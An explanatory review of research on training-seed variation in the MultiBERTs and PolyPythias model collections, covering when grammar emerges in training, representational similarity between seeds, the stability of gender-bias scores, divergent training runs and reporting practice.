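Researchers have used the MultiBERTs mainly to study when a model learns grammar, whether separately trained models learn the same features, and whether bias scores are stable. Models trained from different seeds tend to gain similar abilities at similar points in training. They differ more in where they store what they have learned and in how they answer individual questions. Later work on generative models found similar patterns, and also found a few training runs that went wrong.

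### When do models learn grammar?

Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, tested the intermediate checkpoints from one run, seed 0, on 12 tasks. The tasks covered morphology (word forms, such as singular and plural), syntax, and discourse (how sentences connect). For eight tasks they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a sentence from the model's internal representations. The other four came from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Tracy isn't fired by Jodi's daughter" and "Tracy isn't muttered by Jodi's daughter". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

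Accuracy on morphology was steady from step 20,000, while accuracy on syntax kept fluctuating. Discourse scores started low and rose slowly. This might suggest that BERT learns word forms before sentence structure, but the evidence for that order is weak:

- Step 20,000 is the first checkpoint after the start of training, so nobody could see what happened before it.
- BLiMP scores fluctuated for longer than probe scores on similar tasks, so the type of test may explain some of the instability.
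- On one of the two morphology probes, the result was no better than a control with shuffled labels.

Voloshina and colleagues themselves call the difference between morphology and syntax insignificant, and suggest that the model learns both at the same time.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) retrained five MultiBERTs from their saved starting weights to study the first 20,000 steps of training, saving 29 early checkpoints from each. They could not obtain the original training text, so they used a similar public collection. They continued each run to step 40,000 to check that it followed the official one. Adding the 145 released checkpoints from the same five seeds gave them 290 models.

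Researchers trained probes for nine tasks on every model. They measured accuracy and codelength, the total number of bits needed to describe the probe and correct its predictions. Accuracy alone can mislead because a probe can memorize individual words. Probes for parts of speech scored above 60% even on untrained models. A short codelength means that a simple probe can extract the information.

Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech scores came within 10% of their final value by about step 10,000, which is 0.5% of full training. Grammatical dependencies and coreference took until about step 100,000, and name recognition kept improving after that. The later gains were largest for open-ended categories such as nouns, people and organizations, probably because new names were still appearing in the training data. Scores varied little across the five seeds,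 so this timing is not specific to one run.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the same experiment to test the claim by Tenney, Das and Pavlick that BERT's layers handle linguistic tasks in a natural order. They found a broadly similar order, and the depth at which each kind of information was clearest varied little between seeds. But the order did not settle until about step 500,000. Before then, different tasks relied on much the same layers.

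In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied in more detail how grammar appears, mostly in their own models. They trained three BERTs with a recipe close to that of the MultiBERTs, and the error fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of this drop, some attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Accuracy on BLiMP jumped soon afterwards. When the researchers penalized this kind of attention during training, the jump did not occur.

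They used the MultiBERTs for two checks. In the five runs with intermediate checkpoints, both changes seemed to have happened by step 20,000, so the checkpoints could not show which came first. Across all 25 final models, those whose attention followed grammar more closely did not do better on BLiMP. (The published R² values, −2,821 for prediction error and −317 for BLiMP, are impossible for an ordinary regression line fitted to the same data, so they do not measure how weak the relationship is.)

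The lack of correlation is consistent with the penalty experiment. If all 25 models have developed the attention pattern, small differences in its strength may not matter. Comparing seeds can only reveal the effects of things that vary between them, whereas the penalty suppressed the pattern itself.

### Do separately trained models learn the same features?

Two models can get similar scores but work differently internally, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the directions in which their probes found each kind of information. BERT-Base represents each word as 768 numbers, and a probe picks out a small set of directions, or subspace, in that 768-dimensional space. The angle between two subspaces ranges from 0° if they coincide to 90° if they are perpendicular.

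The angles were consistently above 80° between models from different seeds and around 60° between an official checkpoint and its retrained copy, which had the same starting weights but slightly different training text. The researchers concluded that starting conditions affect representations more than small changes in the data do.

These angles do not show that different seeds learn different things, because the order of neurons in a network is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so two models that differ only in the order of their neurons could be almost 90° apart. A retrained copy starts with its neurons in the same order as the original, while a model from another seed does not. This could explain much of the gap between 60° and 80°.

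Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tried to correct for neuron order. They took MultiBERTs seeds 1 to 5, which make ten pairs, and treated each pair as follows:

1. Run both models on about 100,000 sentences from books and record how each neuron responds to each token.
2. Match each neuron in one model with a neuron in the other so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
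3. For attention, match the neurons within every possible pair of heads, then use those results to match the heads themselves. This keeps the neurons of each head together.
4. Reorder the second model's weights to fit the matching, which does not change what the model computes.
5. Blend the two sets of weights in 21 proportions and measure how well each blend predicts hidden words.

The loss barrier is the error of the worst blend minus the average error of the two original models. A barrier near zero would mean that the models lie in the same valley of the loss landscape once their neurons are in matching order.

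| Treatment of the attention heads | Average loss barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged without matching | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Neurons matched within heads, heads kept in their original order | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| Neurons matched without regard to heads | 3.97 | 0.25 |
| Heads matched, and neurons matched within them | 3.71 | 0.23 |

All four rows also include matching the feed-forward neurons, which process each word separately. The ten pairs are drawn from only five models, so the standard errors are probably too small.

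Matching the heads lowers the barrier, so some of the apparent distance between models comes only from the order of their heads. But the remaining barrier, 3.71, is large. If it is measured in natural logs, as is usual, the worst blend gives the correct word about one-fortieth of the probability that the original models give it. Even after matching, the average correlation between paired neurons was no higher than 0.3.

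The remaining barrier could mean that the models learned different features, or that the matching was poor. One large group of neurons carries information through the whole network and must keep the same order in every layer. When Verma and Elbayad reordered only this group, the barrier rose from 4.95 to at least 7.3, so they left it unmatched in the experiment above. A better matching might exist, so 3.71 is an upper limit on the barrier for the best possible order. (The paper describes the true barrier as "at least as high", which appears to be a mistake.) Matching neurons one to one would also miss a feature that one model stores in a single neuron and another spreads over several.

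In fine-tuned models, reordering lowered the barrier on six of eight GLUE tasks, including from 2.74 to 1.93 on MRPC. It raised the barrier on the other two, from 0.61 to 0.72 on MNLI and from 0.64 to 0.77 on QNLI.

Some similarity measures do not depend on the order of neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares which inputs each model represents as similar. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on language, vision and graph models, using fine-tuned versions of the 25 MultiBERTs as its BERT models. CKA ranked first overall for language but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

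In one test, they checked whether models with more similar representations also gave more similar predictions. For BERT on film reviews, the best measure of representational similarity had a rank correlation of 0.56 with similarity of predictions, compared with 0.48 for CKA. Several measures had negative correlations. CKA was also almost uncorrelated with differences in accuracy (−0.06). Whether two seeds count as similar therefore depends heavily on the measure, so researchers need to choose one that suits their question.

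### Are bias scores for individual professions stable?

The MultiBERTs paper had found that a model's overall bias correlation depends on its seed. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) examined individual professions in the five MultiBERTs runs with intermediate checkpoints. They gave each model sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". They averaged each profession's score over the checkpoints from the second half of training.

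The correlation between two runs was about 0.60, and above 0.40 for every pair. If each score combines a part common to all seeds with a part specific to one seed, a correlation of 0.60 means that the common part accounts for 60% of the variance between professions. Averaging five seeds would raise this to about 88%, by the standard formula for the reliability of an average.

The figure of 0.60 depends on the choice of scale. A profession scores 10 if "he" is ten times as likely as "she", and 0.1 if "she" is ten times as likely as "he". The most strongly male professions can therefore dominate the correlation, and a logarithmic scale might give a different result. Tang and Jiang caution that scores from such sentences do not directly predict bias in a practical task.

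Scores also varied between checkpoints of a single run, even after the model's error had levelled off. In a run of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the standard deviation of each profession's score across late checkpoints was between 21% and 95% of its mean. Scores for professions that were rare in books did not fluctuate noticeably more or less than scores for common ones. A single run provides no evidence about seeds, but this one shows that scores can also depend on when training stops.

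### Do the findings hold for generative models?

BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once and does not generate text. Most current language models generate text from left to right. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) criticized the MultiBERTs for covering only encoders of a single size, with few intermediate checkpoints. They also pointed to limits in two collections of generative models, a set of ten GPT-2 models from Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) and a set of ten Llama-2-7B models from Madaan and colleagues (2024).

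| Set | Type | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Encoder | 110 million | 25 | 28 intermediate, for five runs |
| GPT-2 set | Generative | 124 and 355 million | 10 | 600 |
| Llama-2-7B set | Generative | 7 billion | 10 | 21, not public |
| PolyPythias | Generative | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 50 | 154 |

The PolyPythias extend Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new runs at each of five sizes, or 45 in all, and added the five original runs. Each seed determined the starting weights and how the training program shuffled documents and packed them into sequences.

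Training was largely stable. At a given size, most seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, that means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

The MultiBERTs agreed with each other much more than the Pythia models did. On MNLI, MultiBERTs from different pre-training seeds gave the same label 90.1% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.85 if the three labels are equally common. This does not show that encoders are more consistent, because the MultiBERTs had been fine-tuned for the task they were tested on and the Pythia models had not.

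Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and only these runs had sudden spikes in training error. None of the 40 smaller-model runs met the same criterion. Two failures in ten are consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often such runs go wrong.

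The researchers also looked for warning signs by using a statistical model to sort checkpoints into five states, based on measures such as the size and spread of the weights. The two outlier runs left the usual sequence of states long before their accuracy dropped. However, the researchers couldn't reliably predict a run's final accuracy until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete, which was too late to save much computation.

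Bias scores again varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the cause was small or poorly written benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. As with Winogender, flawed questions alone cannot make seeds differ, but a small benchmark can turn trivial differences between models into large differences in score.

They also repeated the probing method of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues and found that linguistic information again appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which they described as the same timing as in BERT. The timing matches only when measured in steps. Each Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, 16 times as many as a MultiBERTs step, so the Pythia models had trained on far more text by the same step.

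### Do explanations of attention heads carry over to new seeds?

The extra Pythia seeds also let researchers check explanations of how parts of a model work. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the original 14-million-parameter Pythia, two attention heads in layer 3 began to focus on the clarifying word at about the time the model got better at separating the meanings. Disabling these heads hurt the model's performance on the task more than disabling other heads in the same layer.

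Rivière and Trott then traced the same development in nine other seeds of Pythia-14M. The timing was very similar, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head that focused most on the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The finding that holds across these seeds is therefore that Pythia-14M develops such a head early in training, not that the head is in a particular layer. They did not repeat the disabling experiment on the other seeds, so the evidence that these heads cause the improvement is limited to one seed of a 14-million-parameter model.

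This differs from the BERT result, in which the depth of linguistic information varied little between seeds. But the BERT probes averaged information over all 12 layers, which can hide a one-layer shift, while the Pythia analysis was based on the single strongest head.

### How do researchers report seed variation now?

The available models still limit what researchers can report. Klabunde and colleagues had 25 pre-trained copies of BERT but used one copy each of two other language models, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B. Their repeated runs of those two models therefore vary only the fine-tuning, as in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues.

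Researchers who train a model several times may still not report how much every result varies between runs. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied how image classifiers keep relying on a visual cue after it is removed from part of the network. They report some results as a mean and standard deviation over three runs. For the layer at which the cue's influence becomes hard to remove, they instead report the median and interquartile range across images and cues. This range doesn't show how much the median would change with retraining.

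Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If results follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the estimate. Knopov and Shvai's bootstrap intervals, from the same year, do allow for uncertainty from training.
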